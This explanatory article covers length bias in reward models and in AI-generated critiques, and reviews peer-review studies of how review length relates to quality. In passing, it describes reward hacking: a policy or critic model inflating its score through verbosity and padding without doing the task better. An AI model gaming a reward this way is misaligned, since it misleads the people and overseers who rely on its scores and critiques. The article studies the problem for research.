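# Length bias in reward models and AI-generated critiques

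## Reward models, critiques and how length enters a score

Length bias is the part of a text's score that comes from its length alone. It is present if the score changes when someone lengthens the text without changing the content that matters. Most research on length bias concerns the answers of AI chatbots, but it can also affect critiques, which are written assessments that point out the faults in a piece of work, such as peer reviews of scientific papers. AI models now write critiques too, and developers use them to train other models and to help people check what those models produce. If the scoring favours length, a critic (an AI model that writes critiques) can get a higher score by writing more, without finding anything new. But explaining a real fault takes words, so some long critiques deserve their high scores.

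### From pairwise choices to a score

Programs cannot test for many of the qualities that people want in a text, so developers collect comparisons. A person or an AI judge (a language model prompted to score or compare texts) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers then use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any single response.

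The usual method rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. Each item *i* has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

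$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities where they were, so a reward of 5 means nothing on its own.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. For every recorded comparison on a prompt *x* they score the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, and they adjust the model to reduce the loss

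$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin, and rises steadily as the rejected response outscores the chosen one.

This formula has no term for accuracy or helpfulness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls the problem causal ambiguity. A label records which response won but not which of its qualities made it win, so the fitted model falls back on patterns across the whole dataset. It can reduce its loss by using any feature that is more common among winning responses than losing ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that the surface cues a reward model picks up "genuinely predict the chosen response" in its training data, so the fit can be statistically sound and still wrong for the purpose. Length is an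 easy cue to pick up, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects the published evidence, reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones.

### Training and filtering on the score

The reward model's numbers then steer a second model, the policy, which developers train to earn a high reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

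$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy before this training, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is there partly because a reward model is reliable only on texts like those it learned from.

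A cheaper alternative, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples N outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest.

Both procedures search for high scores, whatever produces them. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues place verbosity in the most common class of reward hacking, in which a model exploits surface features that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task. Work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer responses in the preference data.

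*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes that a reward is a quality component plus a coefficient times length. Suppose, for illustration, that the coefficient is 0.002 per word. Two critiques make the same points equally well, but one also has 200 words of padding, which is added text with no new useful information. The padding adds 0.4 to the score. Since σ(0.4) is 0.599, the padded critique wins about 60% of comparisons. With 500 words of padding, it would win 73%. Even if the short critique were ahead by 0.3 on quality, it would score 0.1 lower than the one with 200 words of padding.

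That 60% assumes a judge whose choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. Best-of-N has no such noise, so between these two critiques it keeps the padded one every time. Policy training can also magnify the preference for padding. The known solution to the objective above multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution to train critics. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the padded critique against the plain one by $e^4$, or about 55. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, and β means little without the scale of the rewards, so 55 is not a forecast.

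### What critiques are for

The oldest use of critiques is to advise an author. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021, *A billion-dollar donation*) note that peer reviewers both suggest improvements to a manuscript and judge its quality, so a single review helps the author revise the manuscript and the editor decide whether to publish it.

A critique meant to help a human evaluator has a different purpose from one meant to guide a revision. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. The evaluator wants to reach a correct verdict, often quickly, and padding takes up their attention even when it is accurate.

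A critique can also serve as a training signal. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a critic comments on a first response, the policy revises it, and revisions that beat the originals become the preferred responses in new training pairs. Unlike a bare score, a critique can specify which aspect of a response is weak and how to fix it. But the critic also needs training, during which its critiques are themselves scored. A length bias in that reward affects the critic directly, and any habits the critic learns then reach the policy through its advice.

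### Length, effort, perceived quality and refinement gain

Arguments about long critiques often confuse four quantities, of which length is the easiest to measure. Reviews in the database of Publons, a service that logs peer reviews, averaged about 390 words in 2021, according to Aczel and colleagues. Human reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, averaged 454 words with a standard deviation of 230 in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), and all the language models compared there wrote substantially longer reviews.

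Effort is the time and attention that went into the critique. Aczel and colleagues take reviewing time from surveys rather than converting their word count into hours. Reviewers in those surveys reported typical times of 5 to 8.5 hours per review. These times are self-reported from memory, and the paper treats them with some suspicion. More time is also not clearly better. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide to peer reviewing for librarians, cites one study in which spending four hours or more was associated with better reviews, and another that found no further improvement after three.

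Length is a weak clue to effort when the author is an AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that the ICLR reviews it classed as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, while human or AI-assisted reviews averaged 424. Its own AI reviewing agent averaged 1,341 words because the researchers had specified a detailed, structured format.

Perceived quality is the rating that a person, an AI judge or a reward model gives a critique after reading it. For example, *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences* (Frachtenberg and Koster, 2020) collected 918 responses from authors about the reviews they had received. All the respondents had had papers accepted, which may have influenced their view of the reviewers.

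Refinement gain is how much a work improves when it is revised in response to a critique. If *S* scores the work, $y_0$ is the original and $y_1$ is the revision, the gain is $S(y_1)-S(y_0)$. Yu and colleagues use a similar measure called critique utility, which is the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original, with a tie counting as half. For their training data, they drew five revisions per critique and had an AI judge compare each with the original twice, once in each order, so each critique's utility averages ten verdicts. The gain can be zero or negative. When *CriticGen* (2026) tested its critic, 73% of the answers improved after revision, 20% stayed level and 7% got worse.

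In Kim and colleagues' experiments on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, a critique's perceived quality was a poor guide to its refinement gain. They held the first response and the revising model fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. An AI judge that saw the critique but not the revision rated the larger critics' work higher, yet the revisions were on average hardly any better. When they instead kept the critique and used a larger revising model, the gains grew substantially. Refinement gain therefore depends on the critique and the reviser together. An automatic evaluator supplied *S* for all such figures, so if that evaluator has a length bias, a revision that only grew longer will register as a gain.

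### How length and quality come to move together

Longer critiques sometimes score higher because the extra words are useful. A critique that explains five faults is longer than one that explains two, and it gives the person whose work is being reviewed more to act on. *Being critical and constructive* advises reviewers to give the reasoning behind each suggestion, since vague comments frustrate authors, and holds that longer reviews are generally better than very brief ones. When length reflects useful content, shortening critiques makes them worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

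The length and quality of a review can also share a cause. A diligent reviewer reads closely, finds more and writes more, but a minimum word count would not make a careless reviewer diligent. A badly flawed manuscript also gives the reviewer more to object to and the author more room to improve, so long reviews would precede large improvements even if authors ignored them.

Alternatively, longer critiques may score higher only because of how the scorer judges them. The extra text is padding that doesn't help improve the work, but it raises the score anyway, perhaps because a longer critique seems more diligent. Researchers have tested for this in peer review by padding some reviews and comparing the ratings.

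Length bias is a change in score caused by length when the content that matters is held fixed. For a critique, that content is its review points (the self-contained criticisms it makes), their correctness, and as much explanation as the reader needs to use them. Scores can still correlate with length without this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes the same distinction for answers to school mathematics questions, which a writer can shorten or lengthen without making them wrong. It holds that length should not affect the reward once correctness is fixed. The lengthened answers averaged 477 words. Length bias can favour either longer or shorter text, and the paper found that some state-of-the-art reward models penalise verbose correct answers.

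### Why a correlation is not enough

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted reward against length for 4,000 model outputs and took the strong correlation as evidence of length bias. They may well have been right about that reward model, but the plot would look much the same if the longer outputs had simply been better.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) argue in *RATE* that comparing the average reward of long responses with that of short ones mixes the effect of length with everything else that differs between the two groups. They define the effect of length as the average of $R(Y(1))-R(Y(0))$, where *R* is the reward and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a long and a short version of the same response, alike in all other respects. To show how far the two measures can differ, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing averages then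 made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward, when the typos were responsible.

Perfectly matched versions of a response that differ only in one attribute, such as length, do not exist. Reber and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each response to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. Side effects such as corrected typos then appear in both rewrites and tend to cancel. On several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the simple comparison suggested, and they propose that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact. That goes a little far, because the cancellation is guaranteed only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward, and a model told to lengthen a text may also add substance. Their result is still a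 good reason to distrust a bare correlation between length and reward. A lack of correlation also proves little, since a bonus for length can be offset if the longer critiques happen to be worse.

A reward model's preference for longer answers may have little effect on its accuracy on a given test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined how reward models' choices between two candidates varied with the difference in the candidates' lengths. On its utilitarianism test, every model favoured the longer candidate, but the estimated accuracy for candidates of equal length was within 0.03 of the raw accuracy.

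Different kinds of study therefore answer different parts of the question. Records of real peer reviews can show whether longer reviews go with higher ratings or better papers, but they cannot easily separate diligence from padding. An experiment that pads a critique without changing its points isolates the effect of padding on the rating, but it does not measure whether the critique improves anyone's work. Measuring improvement requires someone to revise the work, and the result is specific to that reviser and scoring method. Matched pairs can reveal length bias in a reward model but, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge of their method, they do not establish how a policy trained on that reward will behave. Training a policy does establish this, but if its outputs get shorter under a length penalty, researchers still have to check whether the missing words were padding.

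## Observational studies of review length, reviewer effort and paper quality

Researchers have used large collections of peer reviews from journals and conferences to check whether longer reviews go with better papers or more satisfied authors. In all of these studies, the reviewers chose how much to write, so the results are correlations. The results also conflict, partly because researchers measured review quality in very different ways.

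### Review length and later citations

Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, tested whether papers that received longer reviews were later cited more. They took word counts from Publons and matched them to citation records in the Web of Science. Publons held only one review for about 94% of the papers, and they picked one at random for each of the others. After they removed incomplete records and extreme lengths, 57,482 publications remained, with a mean review length of 416 words and a median of 302.

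Papers in Publons are not typical of science as a whole. For example, 74% of them acknowledged funding, compared with 54% of the 12.3 million Web of Science papers used as the reference population. Maddi and Miotti corrected for this with raking, a method from survey research that gives each paper a weight. If funding were the only difference, each funded paper would count as 0.73 of a paper and each unfunded one as 1.75, so that the funded share matched that of the reference population. Raking makes this adjustment for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until all the shares match. Maddi and Miotti adjusted for publication year, open access, funding, number of countries, discipline and journal impact.

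They then sorted the reviews into five length classes and fitted a regression of the form

$$\log(1+C_i)=\alpha+\sum_k \beta_k L_{ik}+\gamma X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $C_i$ is the number of citations to paper *i*, and $L_{ik}$ is 1 if its review falls in length class *k* and 0 otherwise. $X_i$ stands for the control variables: the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers), open access, the numbers of funders and countries, discipline and year. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Each $\beta_k$ compares one length class with a reference class, among papers that are alike on all the controls. A value of 0.1, for instance, would mean that $1+C$ is about 10% higher.

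Only papers in the two longest review-length classes, 947 to 1,612 words and 1,613 to 2,891 words, had significantly more citations. Together, these classes contain about 10% of the papers.

In a blog post, Maddi described 947 words as a "critical threshold", but this is only the lower edge of the fourth class. An algorithm set the class edges from natural groupings in the word counts, without using citations. With different classes, the association might have appeared to begin at 700 or 1,200 words. In an earlier version of the study, *On the peer review reports* (2023), Maddi and Miotti put the word count itself into the regression. They found no relationship below 200 words and excluded those reviews. Eight of their nine models of the remaining reviews showed a positive association.

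### Why citations are weak evidence of improvement

Maddi and Miotti treat review length as a sign of how many changes the reviewer asked for, and citations as a sign of how good the paper became. They acknowledge that citations also reflect self-citation, courtesy between colleagues and arbitrary choices about which of many relevant papers to cite. Papers on fashionable topics also attract citations, regardless of how well they were reviewed.

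Citation counts also describe only the finished paper, so these data cannot show refinement gain without a measure of the submission. A strong manuscript might attract a careful reviewer who writes at length, then earn citations it would have earned anyway. Maddi and Miotti raise this possibility and suggest controlling for author reputation. They also suggest comparing preprints with published versions to see whether longer reviews precede larger changes. That would come closer to measuring improvement, although large changes do not always improve a paper.

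The sample is also selective. Reviewers choose which reviews to log on Publons, and those who wrote a thorough report may be keener to log it than those who wrote a quick paragraph. Raking cannot correct for this because it balances the papers' characteristics, not the reviewers' choices. The data also cover only published papers, so they omit long reviews that led to rejection or made demands the authors could not meet. In the remaining cases, the authors answered the criticism well enough to satisfy an editor, which could make long reviews look more productive than they are.

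Journals usually consult more than one reviewer, so a single review is a noisy measure of the criticism the authors received. This flaw probably biases the results in the opposite direction, because such noise tends to hide a real association.

### Longer reviews at higher-impact journals

An earlier analysis, Clarivate's *It's not the size that matters*, covered 378,561 first-round reviews on Publons, which the company owns. Reviews were longer at journals with higher impact factors, so a study of citations has to control for the journal. The Clarivate team suggested that reviewers may put more work into reviews for journals where they hope to publish, or that the editors of those journals may recruit more reviewers from European countries, where reviews tend to be longer. The team declined to say whether longer reviews were better.

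The average length of reviews logged on Publons fell from 457 words in 2016 to 342 in 2017. This may reflect a change in who logged reviews rather than in how people reviewed, because the number of reviewers on Publons more than doubled over the same period and the early members may have been unusually committed to peer review.

In *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness*, Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023) compared the content of 10,000 reviews from 1,644 biomedical journals. They labelled 2,000 sentences by content by hand, then trained a language model to label the rest. The median review was 185 words long in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact factors and 387 in the tenth with the highest. Most of the additional text discussed the papers' methods, which took up about 6 sentences in the lowest group and 12.5 in the highest. Every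 other category was longer by two sentences or fewer on average. The share of sentences that offered a suggestion or solution was 37% in the lowest group and 30% in the highest.

So these longer reviews contained closer scrutiny of the methods but few extra suggestions for the authors. An editor judging whether the results are sound might value such reviews more than the authors do. Reviews also varied widely within each group, and Severin and colleagues conclude that a journal's impact factor is a poor guide to the review any one manuscript will get.

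### Scoring the text of a review

Researchers can score the review itself instead of relying on citations. Cabezas del Fierro, Sabaj Meruane and colleagues (2018), in *Peering into peer review*, analysed 313 first-round reports from three Chilean journals covering engineering and technology, higher education, and linguistics. They divided each report into comments and graded every comment by its directness. At the lowest level, the reviewer only hints at a problem, for instance by asking whether the authors have any comments on their equipment. At the middle level, the reviewer might remark that the conclusion could be better. At the highest level, the reviewer tells the authors exactly what to do, such as rewriting two paragraphs to include a more specific definition. They measured a report's feedback quality as the percentage of its comments at the highest level.

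| Direct requests as a share of comments | Reports | Mean length (words) | Mean time to return (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 203 | 574 | 33 |
| 25% to under 50% | 70 | 631 | 32 |
| 50% to under 75% | 26 | 537 | 24 |
| 75% or more | 14 | 407 | 27 |

Cabezas del Fierro and colleagues found no clear relation between feedback quality and either length or time, although the most direct reports tended to be shorter and quicker. The evidence for that tendency is weak because the top group has only 14 reports, and lengths vary so much that its 167-word gap from the bottom group is only about one and a half times the standard error.

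Using a percentage is a bigger problem. A report with two comments, both direct requests, scores 100%, while one with ten direct requests and twenty other comments scores 33%, despite making five times as many requests. Explanatory comments therefore lower the score, and a report with very few comments can reach an extreme score by chance. The measure also doesn't account for whether a request is sensible. The study's more useful finding is that in almost two-thirds of the reports, fewer than a quarter of the comments were direct requests. Word count is therefore a poor proxy for the number of changes a reviewer requested, although Maddi and Miotti used it as one.

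Garcia-Costa et al. (2022), in *Measuring the developmental function of peer review*, built a score with the opposite tendency, intended to measure how far a report could help authors develop their work. They used 1.3 million first-round reports from 740 Elsevier journals. They chose ten subjects that a helpful review might cover, including methods, statistics, limitations, relevant literature and writing. For each subject they picked ten typical terms, used a language-processing program to find related ones, and had people check the results in context, which produced a dictionary of 1,565 terms. A program counts each subject's terms in a report and converts each count to a value between 0 and 1, based on its rank among all the reports. The report's "developmental" score is the average of the ten values.

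A score based on word counts gives longer reports more chances to do well, whether or not their remarks are useful. A reviewer who writes that the tables, statistics and limitations all need attention gets credit for three subjects without identifying a single fault. Garcia-Costa et al. left out constructiveness and objectivity because they were too hard to quantify. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that junior researchers scored about 8% higher than senior ones. Garcia-Costa et al. suggest that senior reviewers may be more concise or may have less time, but the score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

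### Helpfulness ratings and very short reviews

Another approach is to ask the people who receive reviews to rate them. ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, allocates much of its observing time by having every team that submits a proposal review ten others. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, studied nearly 15,000 comments from the 2021 round. The median comment was 685 characters long, or five to six sentences. The 442 proposers who rated the comments they had received found 73% of them very or somewhat helpful.

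Longer comments got better ratings. Proposers judged most comments of under 200 characters to be inaccurate or unhelpful. Beyond that length, the share they found very helpful kept rising, but they still judged 18% of the longest comments to be inaccurate or unhelpful. Two hundred characters is about 30 words, so this threshold has little bearing on whether a 900-word review is better than a 400-word one.

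Proposers also rated comments more favourably when the reviewer had ranked their proposal highly. Those comments tended to be shorter, with a median of 577 characters for a reviewer's top-ranked proposal and 728 to 754 for the four ranked lowest. This bias lowers the ratings of long comments, so for proposals of equal rank the link between length and helpfulness may be stronger than in the raw figures. The ratings still measure perceived quality, and only 41% of proposers expected the comments to be fully or mostly useful for improving future proposals.

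The eleven reviewers who took on fifty or more proposals wrote shorter comments, which proposers rated less helpful. Donovan Meyer and colleagues suggest that a minimum length might reduce the number of unhelpful reviews, though it would not give an overloaded reviewer more time to read.

Very short reviews are also a problem at medical journals. In *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals*, Geldsetzer, Heemann and colleagues (2023) counted the words in 11,466 first-round reviews of 4,038 articles in *The BMJ*, *PLOS Medicine* and *BMC Medicine*. The median review had 425 words, and 17% had fewer than 200. For 21% of the articles, at least half of the reviews used for the editor's first decision were that short. The rate was 7% for *The BMJ* and 27% for *BMC Medicine*.

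Geldsetzer and colleagues assumed that such short reviews are often poor. They reasoned that a reviewer can hardly give detailed feedback in fewer words than an abstract, which in these journals is 250 to 350 words long. They also noted that an existing scale for grading reviews requires 200 words for its top category. These are reasonable arguments for a lower limit, but the study did not test whether the short reviews were worse. They conceded that an outstanding manuscript may need little comment, and all the articles in their sample were good enough for a leading journal to publish.

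### Hours spent reviewing

Many studies of reviewing time count only the days until the reviewer returns the report. That figure is easy to get from a journal's records, but it includes the days the manuscript sat unread. The Chilean study found no clear relation between the number of days and feedback quality. Garcia-Costa et al. found that slower reports had higher developmental scores, but the effect was small. They estimate that, outside the social sciences, taking ten days longer than the median would raise the score by about 3%.

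Black and colleagues (1998) studied how many hours reviewers spent on reviews for a general medical journal. Cabezas del Fierro and colleagues report that in this study, editors' ratings of the reviews rose with the hours spent, up to about three, but had no association with the days taken. They also describe a study by Evans and colleagues (1993), which found that reviewers who wrote good reviews for a medical journal were more likely to have spent over three hours on them. Reviewers under 40 also did better, even after Evans and colleagues allowed for the time spent.

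Returns to reviewer effort seem to level off at around three hours, but the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one journal in the 1990s and relies on an editor's opinion of quality. Editors may find it easier to spot a careless review than to tell a good one from an excellent one, so their ratings could level off while authors were still benefiting from extra effort. Estimates of typical reviewing time have also risen. Two studies from 1990 put it at 2.4 hours and at under two hours per paper, while Clarivate puts it at around five, close to the lower end of the survey estimates that Aczel and colleagues used. If returns do level off, and still do so at around three hours, many reviewers today already spend longer than that.

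### Counting items instead of characters

The number of separate items of information in a review might measure its content better than length does. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, a study of whether reviewing at AI conferences has got worse. They sampled up to 1,000 reviews per conference and year from ICLR (2018 to 2025), NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language processing conferences. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rewrote each review as a list of self-contained items. Two people checked 30 of the lists and found no invented or missing content. The item count covers the summary, the strengths and all criticism and advice, so it is broader than a count of review points.

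The median review had 11 items and about 2,500 characters. The two counts correlate strongly, but they give different accounts of the trend:

- At ICLR, the median length rose by roughly 400 to 900 characters between 2018 and 2025, while the median number of items stayed within one of where it began.
- At NeurIPS, the median length in 2025 was not significantly different from 2021, but the median number of items had fallen by between one and three.

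These ranges are 99% confidence intervals, converted here from the 0-to-1 scale that Kuznetsov and colleagues used. Conclusions about whether reviews became more thorough depend on the measure, since character counts rose at ICLR and held steady at NeurIPS, while item counts held steady at ICLR and fell at NeurIPS.

Changes to the review forms may explain part of this. In 2022 NeurIPS replaced its single box for the main review with several more specific ones, which could affect how reviewers divide their remarks. In 2025 it added a box for a final justification, and any text there counts towards the length even if it only repeats an earlier point. At ICLR the number of items rose until 2023, then fell in 2024, when the conference introduced a new form.

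The extra text at ICLR was not necessarily padding. Kuznetsov and colleagues also counted the sentences that ask the authors to do or clarify something, and the median rose by one to three between 2018 and 2025. A language model's ratings of how easily authors could act on the criticisms also rose, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Reviewers may have been making about the same number of points and explaining them better. An item count misses this improvement because a vague complaint and a precise one each count as one item. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that useless text can inflate a character count and can also mislead human raters.

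They therefore averaged six measures, including length, items, requests and explicit references to parts of the paper. The combined score correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings of three human judges (0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and showed no consistent decline at any of the conferences. The lowest-scoring review, from ICLR in 2019, recommended acceptance and read, in full, "I will add it tomorrow". The highest-scoring review ran to ten pages and led to an offer of co-authorship for the reviewer.

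## Experiments on how evaluators score longer reviews

Unlike the observational studies, an experiment can change a review's length alone. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with reviewers from NeurIPS 2022. The researchers padded finished reviews and gave the original and padded versions to different people.

### Padding reviews at NeurIPS 2022

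The trial was part of a larger study in which 7,740 volunteers evaluated reviews of papers submitted to the conference. Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers that matched the expertise of as many volunteers as possible, picked one review of each paper at random, and wrote a longer version of each review by hand. They opened sections with a sentence that restated the heading, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and restated the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in prose. The original reviews were 200 to 300 words long (mean 268), and the padded versions were 600 to 850 (mean 755).

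An earlier version of the paper, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) by Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, reproduces some of these reviews. In one original, the reviewer lists three weaknesses under the word "Cons". The padded version introduces the same three weaknesses with "Let me now discuss what I perceive are the cons of the paper" and begins each one with a similar phrase. The reviewer's two questions to the authors are also the same.

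The trial had 458 evaluators. Of these, 334 had been ordinary reviewers at the conference and 124 had been meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. None had seen the original reviews. Each evaluator received one paper with either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. They knew the study was about evaluating reviews, but not that it was testing the effect of length. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated it on four criteria, each on a five-point scale.

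The padded reviews had a mean overall score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. On the questionnaire, 3 meant "fair" (for example, a review with limited insights) and 4 meant "good".

Padding raised a review's score by 0.56 points, almost three-quarters of the standard deviation in the quality that evaluators agreed on. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this standard deviation at about 0.76 points, using scores from the larger study and a model that separates agreed quality from each evaluator's leniency and from random variation. The agreed quality includes any bias that the evaluators share, so reviews may differ even less in their real quality.

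### How to read the 0.64

Goldberg and colleagues also compared the scores in pairs. Each pair consists of one evaluator who read the padded version of a review and one who read the original. The pair counts as 1 if the padded version got the higher score, as one half if the scores were equal, and as 0 otherwise. The statistic τ is the average over all such pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{s\in S_p}\sum_{l\in L_p}\left(\mathbb{1}[l>s]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[l=s]\right)}{\sum_{p}|S_p|\,|L_p|}$$

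Here $S_p$ is the set of scores for the original review of paper *p*, and $L_p$ is the set for the padded one. Suppose two people gave the original 3 and 4, and two others gave the padded version 4 and 5. The padded version scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the fourth, so τ is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If padding had no effect, τ would be about 0.5.

In the trial, τ was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69. If we pick one reader of each version at random and settle ties with a coin toss, the reader of the padded version gives the higher score 64% of the time. No evaluator compared the two versions, so this is not the percentage of evaluators who preferred the padded one.

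| Rating | τ | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (seven-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage (five-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (five-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (five-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding (five-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and the largest was for coverage. The questionnaire asked whether the review commented adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and some of the padding restated the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings of these qualities in prose. In a later conference abstract, also titled *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues describe the evaluators as rating both the scores and the text of a review, so the restated ratings gave them no new information. But an evaluator who was checking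 off the required topics might have given credit for the extra sentences, which would explain the larger difference in coverage. Garcia-Costa et al.'s word-counting score can also give credit for repeated information.

The higher ratings for substantiation and constructiveness are harder to justify. A longer introduction to a criticism doesn't add evidence for it or give the authors anything more to act on. Perhaps the evaluators formed a better general impression of the padded reviews and let it influence every rating.

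Padding raised overall scores by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers. The confidence intervals for the two groups' values of τ overlap almost entirely, so this difference is only weak evidence that padding influences more experienced evaluators less.

### How far the result applies

Goldberg and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the evaluators of each review while keeping the same ten reviews. The interval therefore accounts for chance in who evaluated each review but not in which reviews the trial used, so it is narrower than it would be if it covered both. A different ten reviews might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller effect.

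The trial also tested only one amount of padding, which nearly tripled the length of the reviews, so the result does not show whether an extra 50 or 100 words would make a difference. All the originals were short for a machine learning conference, where averages of 400 to 500 words are common. The same padding in an 800-word review might have annoyed evaluators instead.

Some of the padding may have been useful to these evaluators, who had not reviewed the papers themselves. A copy of the abstract could have helped them follow the criticisms without opening the paper, though it would not help the authors, who wrote it. Goldberg and colleagues suggest repeating the test with evaluators who know the papers better. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the higher scores for longer reviews, because one of its examples of the lowest overall score was "a short and dismissive review".

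The evaluators were unpaid volunteers from a single field, and their scores had no consequences for anyone. They might have read more carefully if an award had depended on their scores, but awards would also give reviewers a reason to pad their reviews. NeurIPS already names its top reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of 30 research funding organisations in which over 60% evaluated the quality of every review as standard practice.

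Authors could not take part in the trial because they had already seen the original reviews. But Goldberg and colleagues used the larger study to measure how far authors, like the proposers at ALMA, favour positive reviews. They found 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review recommending that the paper be accepted and one recommending that it be rejected. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar scores from non-authors. The authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, two and a half times the effect of padding.

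### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Real revisions add substance and length together, which makes them harder to evaluate than padding. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) studied such revisions at ICLR 2025 in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They built a system of five language models that commented on reviews soon after reviewers submitted them. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and suggested fixes. They designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points, not to propose new ones. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and authors never saw them.

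The experiment randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to a feedback group and 22,364 to a control group. In the feedback group, the system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews. It classified 2,692 as needing none, and its suggestions for the other 829 failed automatic quality checks. The main comparison kept all of these reviews in the feedback group, so the two groups differed only in their random assignment.

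By the end of the review period, reviews in the feedback group had grown by an average of 21 words, and those in the control group by 7. Being randomly assigned to receive feedback therefore added an average of 14 words per review. Because this average includes everyone in the feedback group, most of whom changed little or nothing, the effect on the reviewers who responded must be larger.

Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% made more than a trivial change, and their reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Those who received feedback but made no such change added 2 words. This comparison is not randomised, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Thakkar and colleagues found that people who submitted early were more likely to revise, and suggest that these reviewers may be better organised and more engaged.

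About 9.4% of reviewers in the control group revised their reviews without any feedback, which gives a rough idea of how much revisers add on their own. If these revisions accounted for all of the control group's growth, they added about 74 words each. If the other control reviews grew by 2 words each, like the unrevised reviews in the feedback group, the figure is about 54. The feedback clearly persuaded more people to revise, but much of the 80-word increase may be typical of any reviewer who returns to a review.

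Assignment to the feedback group also lengthened the discussions that followed. Authors' replies averaged 855 words for the feedback group and 807 for the control group, and the reviewers' answers to those replies averaged 116 and 110 words. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, perhaps because the reviews were clearer. But this evidence is again only about length, and a longer reply could also mean that the reviewer had asked for more. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for papers with none, which was not a significant difference. The study did not measure whether the papers improved.

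### The comparison of old and new versions

Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the first and revised versions of reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 examples.

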